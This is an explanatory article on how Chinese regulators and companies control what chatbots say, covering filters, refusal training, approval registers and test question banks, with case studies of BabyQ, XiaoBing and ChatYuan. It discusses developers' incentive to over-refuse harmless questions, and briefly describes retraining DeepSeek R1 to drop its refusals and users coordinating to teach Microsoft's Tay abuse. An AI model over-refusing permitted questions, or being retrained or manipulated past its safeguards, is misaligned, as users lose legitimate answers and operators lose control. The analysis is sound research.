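# State-approved chatbots and AI systems that departed from the official line in authoritarian countries

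## How authoritarian governments control what chatbots say

The governments of China and Russia restrict what anyone may publish about politics, and they expect companies' public chatbots to stay within the same limits. In a series of cases between 2017 and 2026, however, chatbots and other AI products made statements that the authorities forbid, or gave no answer where officials wanted one.

A government's official line is the position it requires on political questions, including which topics nobody may discuss. A chatbot is off-message when it breaks that line, either by saying something forbidden or by staying silent when it is required to state the government's position. "State-approved" is a looser term. It can mean that a government built the chatbot, that a regulator licensed it, or only that officials openly tolerate it, and the difference matters in determining who failed when a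 chatbot goes off-message.

### Who answers for the text

Authoritarian governments usually leave daily censorship to companies. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, call the Chinese arrangement delegated enforcement. Technology companies monitor and remove content on their own platforms, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Batke and Edelson explain in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, a study for the magazine ChinaFile, that a company can be liable for illegal content even if it did not know beforehand that the content was illegal.

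The regulator also does not issue a full list of what is illegal. Some subjects, such as the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, cannot appear on a public list because it would remind people of them. Batke and Edelson also see vagueness as an advantage for the state, because a company with an official list could excuse itself for anything the list left out. Without an official list, each company keeps its own list of banned words and guesses where the limits are.

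China extended this liability to chatbots in August 2023, when the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect. Article 4 bars content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 9, in the translation that the Library of Congress (2023) quotes, the provider must "assume responsibility as a producer of online information content". A social network carries what its users write. A chatbot company has no such author to point to, and the rule treats it as the producer of what its machine writes. If it discovers illegal output, Article 14 obliges it to stop the output, correct the model by further training and report to the authorities. (China's system for approving chatbots before release came out of the same rules.)

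An order passes from ruler to regulator to company to machine, and it can go wrong at each step. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length a July 2024 Financial Times story in which an employee of a Hangzhou AI company described an audit of its model. CAC officials conducted the audit in the company's conference room, and the model failed for reasons the staff could not work out. They asked other companies, guessed, made adjustments, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

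Companies' own interests also affect how much they censor. Batke and Edelson cite research on the social network Weibo which found that platforms disobeyed censorship directives when obeying would have driven users away. The CAC evidently doubts that platforms always comply, since in 2020 it hired a state research institute to build a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and record how they reacted. Fear of punishment, however, encourages more censorship. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have an incentive to refuse too much when they risk more by letting forbidden text through than by blocking harmless text. This applies especially to chatbots, because companies have to set limits before they know what users will ask.

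### Stored replies and composed replies

How a company can carry out the order depends on how its chatbot produces text. Older chatbots mostly retrieve stored replies. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), Microsoft's own technical account, describes how this works in XiaoIce, which the company launched in 2014. Its engineers collected pairs of messages and replies from social networks, forums and news comments, and then from XiaoIce's own chats with users, which had supplied more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. When a user writes, the program searches this collection for up to 400 candidate replies, ranks them and sends the best. A small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, writes a few more candidates for subjects with few stored replies. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

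Political control over such a bot mostly means deleting unwanted replies from its database. Engineers can delete any stored reply they find, and Microsoft's engineers did remove pairs with "inappropriate content". But nobody can read 30 billion pairs, and a harmless reply can become political when the program attaches it to a new question. For example, "Not really" is harmless in answer to a question about the weather but could be scandalous if the question is about the head of state. The bot also reuses its own past chats, so it may repeat a bad reply that nobody noticed.

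A large language model composes its answers instead of choosing them from a store of replies. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its answers usually involve some chance, so the same question can produce different ones. What the model has learned about a banned event is stored somewhere among billions of numbers, called weights, so an engineer cannot simply find it and delete it. When a company publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable computers can run or retrain it.

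### Where a company can intervene

A company can control what a large language model says through its input, its training and its output. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots, "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" Liu was a Chinese writer and human rights defender who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. None of the chatbots gave any information about his life. Several controls can produce that result.

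The earliest point of control is the choice of text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. China's national standard for chatbots, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires companies to sample each source of text, reject any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter the rest. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how governments can turn AI safety methods to censorship, rate control over pretraining text as the deepest form of control and the most expensive. A model cannot reproduce facts missing from its pretraining text unless someone supplies them later, but changing that text means training the model again. Even without new filtering, a model trained on text left over after state censorship becomes less likely to reflect the views the censors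 removed, according to *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025).

This control is incomplete in the case of Liu Xiaobo. Chinese text may seldom mention him, but foreign lists of Nobel laureates do, and companies have a reason to want foreign text. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* points out that varied sources make a model more capable, but also more likely to write what Beijing forbids. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study wrongly described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. The answer alone doesn't show whether it came from a gap in the training text or some later adjustment.

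In post-training, developers teach the model how to respond by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding better ones. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the CAC has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The advantage of this method is that the model generalises from the examples, so it can refuse a question about Liu even when the wording is not on any list.

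Post-training does not reliably remove a model's knowledge of sensitive subjects. The models in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) all recognised the same sensitive political content but handled it differently. Reviewers who read four models' answers to the same 32 prompts in Chinese found four distinct strategies. Because the knowledge remains, others can recover it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers retrained R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions it had previously refused without losing its ability to reason. Yet the refusals are more than superficial. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's political refusals persist across languages and pass to smaller models that developers train on its answers.

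A quicker method is the system prompt, hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation. A line telling the model to avoid discussing dissidents would cover Liu, cost almost nothing and take effect at once. It would leave the model's knowledge and habits unchanged, but the side effects of such instructions are hard to predict. The clearest example in Ball and Hackemann's account is from the United States and did not involve a government order. Elon Musk's company told its chatbot Grok to be more "politically incorrect", among other changes to its instructions, and Grok then praised Hitler.

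Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web before they answer and compose the reply from the pages they find. Retrieval can undo the work on the training text, because a model trained on text without Liu's name can still find his biography online. The company can restrict the search to approved sources or filter the results, but neither removes what the model learned in training. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied how five large Chinese services censor searches. They intercepted the traffic between the user's app and the company's servers, and found that the services filtered at the search stage but still sent the app search results from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, both of which China blocks.

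The remaining controls are separate pieces of software around the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers it. The national standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company must update every week, and a filter with Liu's name on its list will block the question every time. Ablove and colleagues found that the filters in four of the five services blocked the same questions in all five rounds of testing. But a keyword filter misses questions that contain none of the listed words, such as "Which Chinese citizens have won a Nobel Prize?"

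An output filter checks the model's text and can block, replace or delete it. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese laureates, the answer named several scientists, then vanished entirely when the letters "Liu" appeared. An output filter can catch what every earlier control has missed, but it is erratic. In tests by Ablove and colleagues, 349 questions triggered an output block at least once, but only 29 did so in all five rounds. The most likely reason is that the model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain the text that triggers the filter.

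Companies layer these controls because they do not trust any of them alone. Ablove and colleagues say in their conference slides that trained refusal is not necessarily reliable enough for strict censorship, whereas Chinese internet companies have spent years perfecting separate blocking. Lider's *china creates socialist artificial intelligence* (2024) retells a Financial Times interview in which an employee of a Beijing start-up said that filtering matters a great deal because the firm's core model answers with very little restraint.

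The national standard allows for this as well. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model and judge its unprocessed output, and the model passes if 90% of the answers are acceptable. The test questions are designed to draw out unacceptable answers, so the share in everyday use should be far smaller, but with millions of users even a small share means many unacceptable answers.

Liu and colleagues point out that a limit in the surrounding service affects only that company's own product, while a limit in the model's weights is present in every copy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids the company's filters but still gets the effects of its post-training.

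### Three ways of going off-message

Most of these controls exist to stop chatbots from making forbidden statements. If a chatbot names people killed in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, calls Taiwan a country or insults the leader, then under the law the company has published prohibited content.

A chatbot can also fail by staying silent when the government wants an answer, and a company can cause this by blocking forbidden statements too zealously. Regulators do not let companies avoid the risk by refusing every political question. China's standard requires companies to keep two sets of test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and may refuse no more than 5% of those in the other, which has to cover China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. Developers therefore have to teach the model which parts of Chinese history to discuss. In Russia,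 too, public figures have accused chatbots of disloyalty for saying nothing.

A bot that fetches replies, or an assistant that searches the web, may also repeat a slur on the nation that a stranger once posted, even if the user asked nothing political. Deleting the source fixes the problem, at least until another search finds a similar post. Copied and composed sentences look the same on the user's screen, so a journalist who reports that "the AI" insulted the country may not know which it was. The company can check, but it has a strong incentive to blame an outside source.

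### What counts as evidence

Many such incidents become public through a user's screenshot, which is weak evidence even when the user is honest. Anyone can edit the picture or crop out an earlier message that told the chatbot what to write. A screenshot often omits the date and the product version, and it shows a single answer from a system that may answer differently a minute later. A failed attempt to repeat the answer also proves little. The company may have added a keyword to its filter before a reporter tries the same question, and some of these systems seldom behave the same way five times in a row, as the 29 questions out of 349 show. News stories that all reprint one screenshot provide no further evidence.

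A reporter's own test is better because the reporter knows what came before the answer and can tell readers how to try it. Reporters Without Borders named the three products it tested, set each account's location to New York, and entered more than 100 prompts in simplified Chinese on about 30 topics. Readers can repeat that test, though the organisation gives no figures for how often each chatbot refused. Pan and Xu asked each model 145 questions, 100 times each in separate conversations, which is enough to distinguish a recurring response from a one-off.

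A company's reaction is also evidence, but an apology or sudden withdrawal usually confirms only that something happened, not the chatbot's exact words. Refusals to answer are even harder to document. When a censor deletes a post, researchers can find and count the gap, as Liu and colleagues observe, but only the user who asked the question sees a chatbot's refusal.

### Speech and action

A chatbot that refuses to answer the question about Liu Xiaobo complies in speech, which means it says what its government wants and avoids what it forbids. Loyalty in action is a larger demand. It requires a system that can do things, such as run software, send messages or operate equipment, to keep serving its government's aims when it could do otherwise.

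The boundary between controlling what a chatbot says and controlling what it does is sometimes blurred, as when a model refuses to help plan a rally. Liu and colleagues note that limits on a language model affect ordinary tasks such as organising, drafting and translating, which social media moderation never did. Post-training can shape how a model handles these tasks because it changes how the model responds to any request. A keyword filter checks only text, so it can block a banned name without checking anything else the system does.

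## BabyQ and XiaoBing, removed from Tencent's QQ in 2017

The earliest of these cases concerns two chatbots that the Chinese internet company Tencent introduced in March 2017 on QQ, its messaging app with more than 800 million users. BabyQ, drawn as a penguin, came from the Beijing company Turing Robot. XiaoBing, drawn as a little girl, was a version of Microsoft's XiaoIce, whose name is the English form of the same Chinese words. Both chatbots gave weather forecasts and horoscopes and made small talk. China did not yet license chatbots, so they were state-approved only in the sense that officials tolerated them. In April, the official China News Service described the bots as all the rage but "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack", according to BBC Monitoring's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*.

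### The first week of August

Users had begun to share screenshots of political conversations with the bots. The Taiwanese edition of Apple Daily published several on 1 August, judging by the link in Language Log's *Banned by Beijing*. In the most quoted one, a user writes "Long live the Communist Party!" and BabyQ answers, in the translation given by Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017), "Do you think such a corrupt and useless political system can live long?" According to Shanghaiist's *Opinionated chatbot removed by Tencent* (2017), BabyQ also defined a patriot as someone who accepts heavy taxes and collusion between politicians and corporations without complaint. When a user asked XiaoBing about its "China dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan for a stronger nation, it answered that it wanted to go to America.

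Both bots were available until Wednesday 2 August, according to The Register's *Off-messenger* (2017), which relies on a Financial Times story. Tencent confirmed that it had removed them but gave no reason. It said that the service would resume after improvements and that independent companies provided the bots. However, This Week in Asia's *My China Dream is moving to the United States*, an article in the South China Morning Post, names Tencent as BabyQ's co-developer. Turing Robot told the newspaper that it was not aware of the removal.

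Other copies of the bots stayed online. A test version of BabyQ on Turing Robot's website answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. This Week in Asia tried Tutu, another Turing product, on Thursday, and Reuters tried BabyQ on Turing's site on Friday 4 August. By then both bots were changing the subject. XiaoBing was still running on WeChat, Tencent's other large messaging app.

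### What reporters obtained themselves

The most sensational lines come from screenshots, and Reuters could not verify the exchange about the corrupt political system. English-language reports variously have BabyQ attacking a "political system", a "political regime" and a "political party", probably because they translated the same screenshot differently. The Register and Business Insider's *Tencent removed Microsoft's Chinese AI chatbot after it posted unpatriotic messages* (2017) both attribute the reply "I'm having my period, wanna take a rest" to XiaoBing, but a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, quoted by Language Log, places it directly after BabyQ's answers, as if BabyQ had given it.

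The Financial Times had better evidence, because its reporters could use the test version on Turing's website. According to Shanghaiist, the newspaper asked BabyQ whether Taiwan was part of China, and the bot replied, "For this question, I don't know yet." The Register reports that the same test version answered "No" to the question about the party after the removal, but does not say who asked it. Reuters attributes an identical "No" to posts about BabyQ on QQ. If these were separate conversations, BabyQ gave that answer at least twice.

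Both answers broke the official line. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, so a Chinese chatbot breaks that line even by saying it doesn't know. Both answers are much milder than the remark about corruption. They don't prove that BabyQ made that remark, but they make it more believable, because a bot that would answer "No" when asked if it loved the party evidently had no working block on the subject.

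The evidence against XiaoBing is weaker. Reuters traced the answer about America to a screenshot. The journalists who tried XiaoBing after the removal used the WeChat version, which gave them no comparable answers. XiaoBing replied "$_$!" when Business Insider asked whether it was patriotic.

### Who decided on the removal

Nobody established whether the government ordered Tencent to act. An early version of the Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Chinese rebel chatbots BabyQ and XiaoBing re-educated after rogue rants* (2017), began by saying that China had taken the bots down. The later version no longer named China as responsible. Shanghaiist wrote that Tencent had been forced to remove BabyQ but did not say by whom. This Week in Asia said it was unclear whether Tencent had been ordered to act or had censored itself. The internet regulator did not answer Reuters.

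Tencent did not need a government order to remove the chatbots, though one would have been plausible at the time. The Communist Party was preparing for its congress that autumn, and the authorities were tightening control of the internet. Qiao Mu, an independent expert on censorship, told This Week in Asia that companies "don't want to get into trouble". A Turing Robot representative, who gave only the surname Liu, said that the company had screened sensitive words ever since it launched its chatbots, using a database of more than 100,000 of them. It treated all political questions as sensitive, along with violence and sex. "The government didn't tell us to do so, but we have our concerns," Liu said. Where the state makes companies do the censoring, the lack of a known order is little evidence of how much pressure Tencent was under.

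### How small talk became politics

If Turing screened political questions from the start, BabyQ's answers need explaining. Microsoft's *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* is the most detailed description of a bot of this generation. It can only suggest a likely cause, because it describes XiaoIce as it was in 2018, a year after the removal, and another company made BabyQ. XiaoIce mostly answered by searching a huge collection of past messages and replies.

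The program chose among the replies it found by scoring each one on how well it fitted the user's message, the earlier conversation and XiaoIce's persona, an 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour. Microsoft trained the scoring on examples graded from 0, for a reply likely to end the conversation, to 2, for one likely to drive it forward. The company's main measure of success was the average number of turns in a conversation, which reached 23 for XiaoIce. The grades took no account of whether a reply was true or politically safe. For safety, Microsoft relied on filtering the collection and on prepared replies, which the program gave when a user's message contained something improper.

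If someone on a forum answered "Long live the Communist Party!" with a sneer and the filters missed it, the sneer would enter the collection as a relevant reply to that slogan. When a user later typed the same slogan, the search would find an almost exact match and return the sneer as a possible reply. A joke about emigrating could turn up in the same way when someone asks about the China dream. The program picks at random among candidates that score above a threshold, so one user may get the joke and another a harmless reply. XiaoIce's neural network could pick up the same attitudes because Microsoft trained it on the same collection.

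XiaoIce already had word filters, but they were poorly suited to catching this exchange. In November 2016, eight months before the removal, CNN's *Microsoft’s Chinese chatbot won’t talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) reported that the bot dodged questions about Tiananmen, Xi and the Dalai Lama. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) quoted a company spokesperson who acknowledged "filtering on a range of topics" but would not say which. A filter that looks for sensitive terms would pass both the question and the answer, because "China dream" is an official slogan that a company has little reason to ban and "go to America" contains no forbidden word.

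BabyQ's "No" is harder to explain, because "Communist Party" should be on any list of political terms. Turing may not have applied its full list to this bot, or the list may have been less thorough than Liu claimed. Tutu avoided a question about the party when This Week in Asia tested it on Thursday ("Can we talk about something else?"), but Turing had good reason to tighten its filters before then, so the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

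Some people took the answers as a sample of public opinion. A Wall Street Journal editorial of 3 August, excerpted at Language Log, argued that the bots had learned from Chinese internet users and that their answers suggested widespread resentment of the country's rulers. It also quoted XiaoBing as calling the Chinese dream "a daydream and a nightmare". A Beijing developer told This Week in Asia that whatever a chatbot says "reflects what we truly think". The design of XiaoIce supports only a weaker claim, that someone wrote something like the retrieved answer. The answer doesn't show how many people agree, because a single stored reply is enough to produce it and the scoring favours replies that keep people talking over typical ones.

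According to BBC Monitoring, a former Tencent employee told Apple Daily that the developers had clearly built the app with universal values in mind instead of "Chinese characteristics". Little supports this explanation. Turing's screening and Microsoft's filters are evidence against it, and ordinary web conversation can explain the answers without assuming that the developers held liberal views.

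### The comparison with Tay

Many reports compared the two bots with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and that was online for less than a day. Users made what Microsoft called a coordinated effort to teach it abuse, and it was soon denying the Holocaust. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay at first parroted users and later produced offensive messages of its own.

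The comparison holds for the basic weakness, since a bot that learns from people will sometimes repeat what its owner would never publish. Users could teach XiaoIce too, because it reused past chats. BBC Monitoring, citing media outside state control, says that mischievous users had targeted the QQ bots.

The QQ screenshots show users asking the bots provocative questions, but none of the reports shows an organised attempt to teach them the answers. The bots had been running for about four months, so their answers could have come from old forum posts as easily as from recent pranks. Microsoft apologised for Tay in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and promised to get better at anticipating "malicious intent", but it did not immediately respond to Reuters about XiaoBing. Tencent never said what had been wrong with the answers, and explaining this in China would have meant repeating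 them.

A year earlier, commentators had instead asked why XiaoIce stayed polite when Tay had not. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that censorship might protect the Chinese bot. Bright wrote that nobody could teach it about the Tiananmen massacre because censors would delete the messages. Lili Cheng of Microsoft similarly told The Register that Twitter had free speech, including trolls, while the Chinese government censored particular words online.

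The events of 2017 weaken this theory but don't quite refute it. Bright's example was a banned historical event, and none of the reported answers mentioned one. They were sarcasm, a joke about emigrating and a plain "No". Censors who search for names and dates can keep Tiananmen out of a bot's source material fairly well, but ordinary irreverence is much harder to remove because it mostly uses inoffensive words.

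### Repair by changing the subject

On Friday, Reuters asked the bot on Turing's website several times whether it liked the party, and each time it replied "How about we change the topic". It gave similar deflections when asked about Taiwan and about Liu Xiaobo, who had died the month before. Someone at Turing had almost certainly changed the bot, since the same site had produced a "No" at most two days earlier, and a program that varies its answers is unlikely to repeat the same evasion several times by chance.

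XiaoBing also evaded questions on WeChat. It told Reuters that it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics, and it answered a question about Taiwan with "What are your dark intentions?" When Reuters asked for China's population, the bot gave no number and called the country "The nation I most most most deeply love".

Making a chatbot evade a topic is an easy fix. According to Microsoft, XiaoIce already had prepared replies to messages with improper content, such as "let us talk about something else", so its engineers could block a topic by adding words to the list that triggers those replies. They would not need to find the offending reply among billions or retrain the system. A user who asked directly about the party would then get no incriminating reply to screenshot.

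The offending reply may still be in the collection, though, and a question worded in an unexpected way can retrieve it. Evasive replies can also attract publicity. In 2016, the dissident Su Yutong posted some of XiaoIce's on Twitter as evidence of censorship, and CNN and Fortune covered the story. One of the replies, to a message about toppling the Communist Party, was "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab."

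A bot that answers a question about Taiwan with "What are your dark intentions?" changes the subject, but it does not affirm the government's position that Taiwan belongs to China. In 2017 Chinese companies could treat not answering as the safe choice, though Russians would soon accuse Yandex's assistant Alice of disloyalty for doing the same. When Reporters Without Borders asked much newer Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the reply was still "Let's change the subject."

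Censoring a chatbot can also make it worse for users. Qiao doubted that anyone would want a chatbot that repeats the party newspaper, the People's Daily, and XiaoIce's later history partly supports that doubt. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* reports that the bot returned to QQ but later disappeared from WeChat, for reasons that Li Di, the head of the company that now runs it, would not discuss. Li said on a podcast that the developers had built "an enormous filter system" to keep XiaoIce away from sex and politics, and that it made the bot "dumber". Long-standing users complained that the change had damaged their relationships with XiaoIce.

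## ChatYuan's suspension and China's approval rules

In late 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model, and Chinese companies rushed to build rivals. Yuan Yu, a company in Hangzhou, launched one of the earliest, ChatYuan, on 3 February 2023, but it was offline within a week. Unlike XiaoIce, which mostly retrieved its answers, ChatYuan composed them.

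### Three days or six

Taiwan News reported that ChatYuan was suspending its service "merely three days after release", while Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* said it ran for six days. Both give 3 February as the launch date. Six days is better supported because only Global Voices dates the suspension notice, to 9 February, and it includes a screenshot of the notice. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'... Concerns Over Criticism Like "Lifelong Rule"* also says three days, but it relies on Taiwan News for ChatYuan's answers and probably took the number from there too.

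A later notice attributed the interruption to "system maintenance" and said the service would return soon. Taiwan News cited a Hong Kong report that it was expected back on 13 February. It may well have come back. The American democracy organisation Freedom House, in *Beijing's impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba "golden shares" (February 2023)* (2023), described ChatYuan as running inside WeChat and did not mention an interruption.

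### Answers on Ukraine, the economy and Xi

The answers that made ChatYuan famous come from users' screenshots. In one, the chatbot called Russia's military action in Ukraine a war of aggression, a description the Chinese government avoids.

In another screenshot, ChatYuan answered a question about the Chinese economy. It began by crediting the "new normal", Xi's term for a period of slower growth, with positive effects. It then listed weak growth, too little investment, falling business efficiency, pollution and a severe property bubble, and concluded that the outlook gave no grounds for optimism. The wording, including the phrase "our analysis", resembles a bank's market report. The Chinese text that Global Voices reproduces lists the property bubble twice, a slip typical of weak language models. ChatYuan was probably imitating the economic commentary that Chinese analysts regularly publish.

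When a user asked about Xi's leadership and the end of his term limits, ChatYuan called him "a great leader, a reformist" and said his Chinese dream promotes world peace. Taiwan News listed Xi's grip on power among the subjects on which the chatbot had contradicted propaganda, but the only answer about Xi that it describes is this praise. The criticism of Xi seems to have been in the users' questions.

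Global Voices reports that the account @CDTChinese got a different result when it asked ChatYuan, "How do you comment on Chinese leader Xi Jinping?" ChatYuan replied, "Your entry contains rule-breaking terms, please re-enter." Either the two users worded their questions differently or Yuan Yu changed its filter between the two attempts. According to Freedom House, the company's founder told reporters that ChatYuan would "filter certain keywords" and have more layers of review than people abroad might expect.

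A Twitter user who shared the economic answer concluded that "An AI that does not lie can't pass the political test." But ChatYuan also praised Xi, which doesn't fit the idea that it was an honest dissident. A language model's answer on a subject tends to resemble what people have written about it, and Chinese writing about Xi is far more flattering than Chinese writing about property prices. Some answers were hardly political. When one user quoted a slogan from the protests against COVID restrictions, "Say no to PCR tests, say yes to freedom", and asked what to say yes to instead, ChatYuan answered "Yes to virus".

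ChatYuan's filter partly explains which questions the chatbot answered. Like XiaoBing's filter, it could block a question containing Xi's name but would let through one about the economy or Ukraine, and no later control blocked the answers.

### How far the cause is known

Nobody confirmed that ChatYuan was taken offline because of the answers in the screenshots, though they are an obvious reason. Yuan Yu declined to comment. The notice cited only a breach of rules, or a "suspected violation of laws" in the version quoted in TheLowDown's *The strange demise of China ChatGPTs competitor*, and did not name a law or mention any of the chatbot's answers.

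CNN's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023) reported that two WeChat apps that gave users access to ChatGPT closed the same month with almost the same explanation. The wording was evidently standard and could refer to forbidden answers, a missing permit or both. Global Voices thought the economic answer was too gloomy under propaganda guidelines that require the media to spread "positive energy". That is the most likely reason for the suspension, which came so soon after the screenshots, but it is an inference.

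### The end of ChatGPT access

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and registering required a phone number from a supported country. Many people used it anyway through small apps on WeChat that passed their questions on to it. Around 10 February, a day after ChatYuan's notice, links to such services reportedly stopped appearing in searches on WeChat and on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, according to Freedom House. In the South China Morning Post article *ChatGPT ban*, Feng found that several accounts had closed or lost their access to WeChat. One operator whose service still worked said regulators had asked it not to speak to the media.

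Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT like services* (2023) later reported that regulators had formally told Tencent and Ant Group, a financial company affiliated with Alibaba, not to offer ChatGPT either directly or through third parties. The regulators also wanted companies to report to them before launching similar products of their own. The Georgetown Security Studies Review dates the instruction to 22 February and names Alibaba instead of Ant.

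The evidence that officials were behind the closures is stronger than in ChatYuan's case, but still indirect. CNN wrote on 24 February that the cause was unclear, and some of the apps cited only "relevant business changes" or "various reasons". But a regulator's request that an operator keep quiet shows at least that officials were paying attention. Caixin's *China's AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot Ban* (2023), a Bloomberg story, noted that some of the articles reporting the orders had disappeared.

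State media had meanwhile released a video claiming that the US government could use ChatGPT to "spread disinformation", citing the chatbot's answers about Xinjiang as evidence. The answers described alleged mass detention and forced labour of ethnic minorities, which Beijing denies. China usually leaves censorship to companies, but that method did not work here. The government could hold Tencent responsible for what appeared on WeChat, but Tencent could only cut WeChat's connection to ChatGPT because it could not retrain OpenAI's model.

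By the summer, companies had a more specific legal reason for removing such apps. On 31 July, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The store told the developers that they lacked the licences China requires for "deep synthesis", the official term for software that generates or alters text, images and sound.

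### The Interim Measures

The regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, two months after ChatYuan's suspension, and the final version three months later. The draft was stricter. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it would have required a government safety review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final rules dropped those fines and limited the review to services for the public. They also mostly require companies to take "effective measures" towards goals that the draft would have made them meet in every case.

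That change matters because nobody can fully predict a chatbot's answers. A company will eventually break a promise never to produce a forbidden sentence, but it can truthfully say that it has taken measures to prevent one. The Chinese central government, which issued the rules through seven agencies on 10 July, gave up little control. Article 4 still requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony, and companies remain liable for what their chatbots write.

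Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory may therefore keep a model that discusses Tiananmen freely for internal use. Article 17 applies to public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

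Article 20 requires the internet regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them. The article would have covered the February action against ChatGPT if it had been in force then. Domestic providers face the penalties in China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 allows the authorities to issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

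### Getting on the register

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies have to file the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and the generative AI service with its provincial office. In practice, a filing works as permission to launch, since officials can test the model and send it back. The process usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

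An app that only connects to another company's filed model needs a simpler registration with the local office. A shop that adds a filed chatbot to its website, for example, does not have to repeat the whole assessment. It must show users the model's name and filing number, so an official who sees a forbidden answer can identify which model produced it.

The register has grown quickly. At the end of 2025 it contained 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it contained 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator added 497 filed services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

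ChinaTalk points out that the register does not count updates to a model. The testing standard requires companies to reassess a model after an important update, but they do this in-house. A chatbot may therefore run for years under the same filing number while the model behind it changes several times.

### The question banks

The Interim Measures do not specify how to test a chatbot. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which sets out the assessment that companies must submit when they file. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other companies helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025. DeepSeek and other companies worked on that version.

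Both documents call for companies to write three banks of test questions and update them every month. The minimum sizes and pass marks are the same in both.

| What the test checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
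| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 2,000 questions must cover 31 types of risk, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. Only three are squarely political: subversion, harm to national security or the nation's image, and separatism. A company needs at least 50 questions on each, or 150 in all. If it wrote only those 150, a random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 75 of them. The pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers, so a model could fail every political question and still pass this test.

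The refusal test is harder to pass that way. With the minimum of 20 questions on each type, about 36 of the 300 sampled questions would fall under the three political types, but a chatbot can answer only 15 of the 300 and still pass. Actual question banks probably contain more political questions than the minimum, judging by the reports on refusal questions that Ball and Hackemann cite.

The company runs the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. Under TC260's rules, at least three people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. In some cases, one person may sign in two roles. The company can admit in the report that it has missed a requirement, provided that it explains why and describes what it has done or will do about it. The regulator then decides whether that is good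 enough, and its own audit may reach a different result from the company's assessment, as the Hangzhou company found.

### What changed in the new standard

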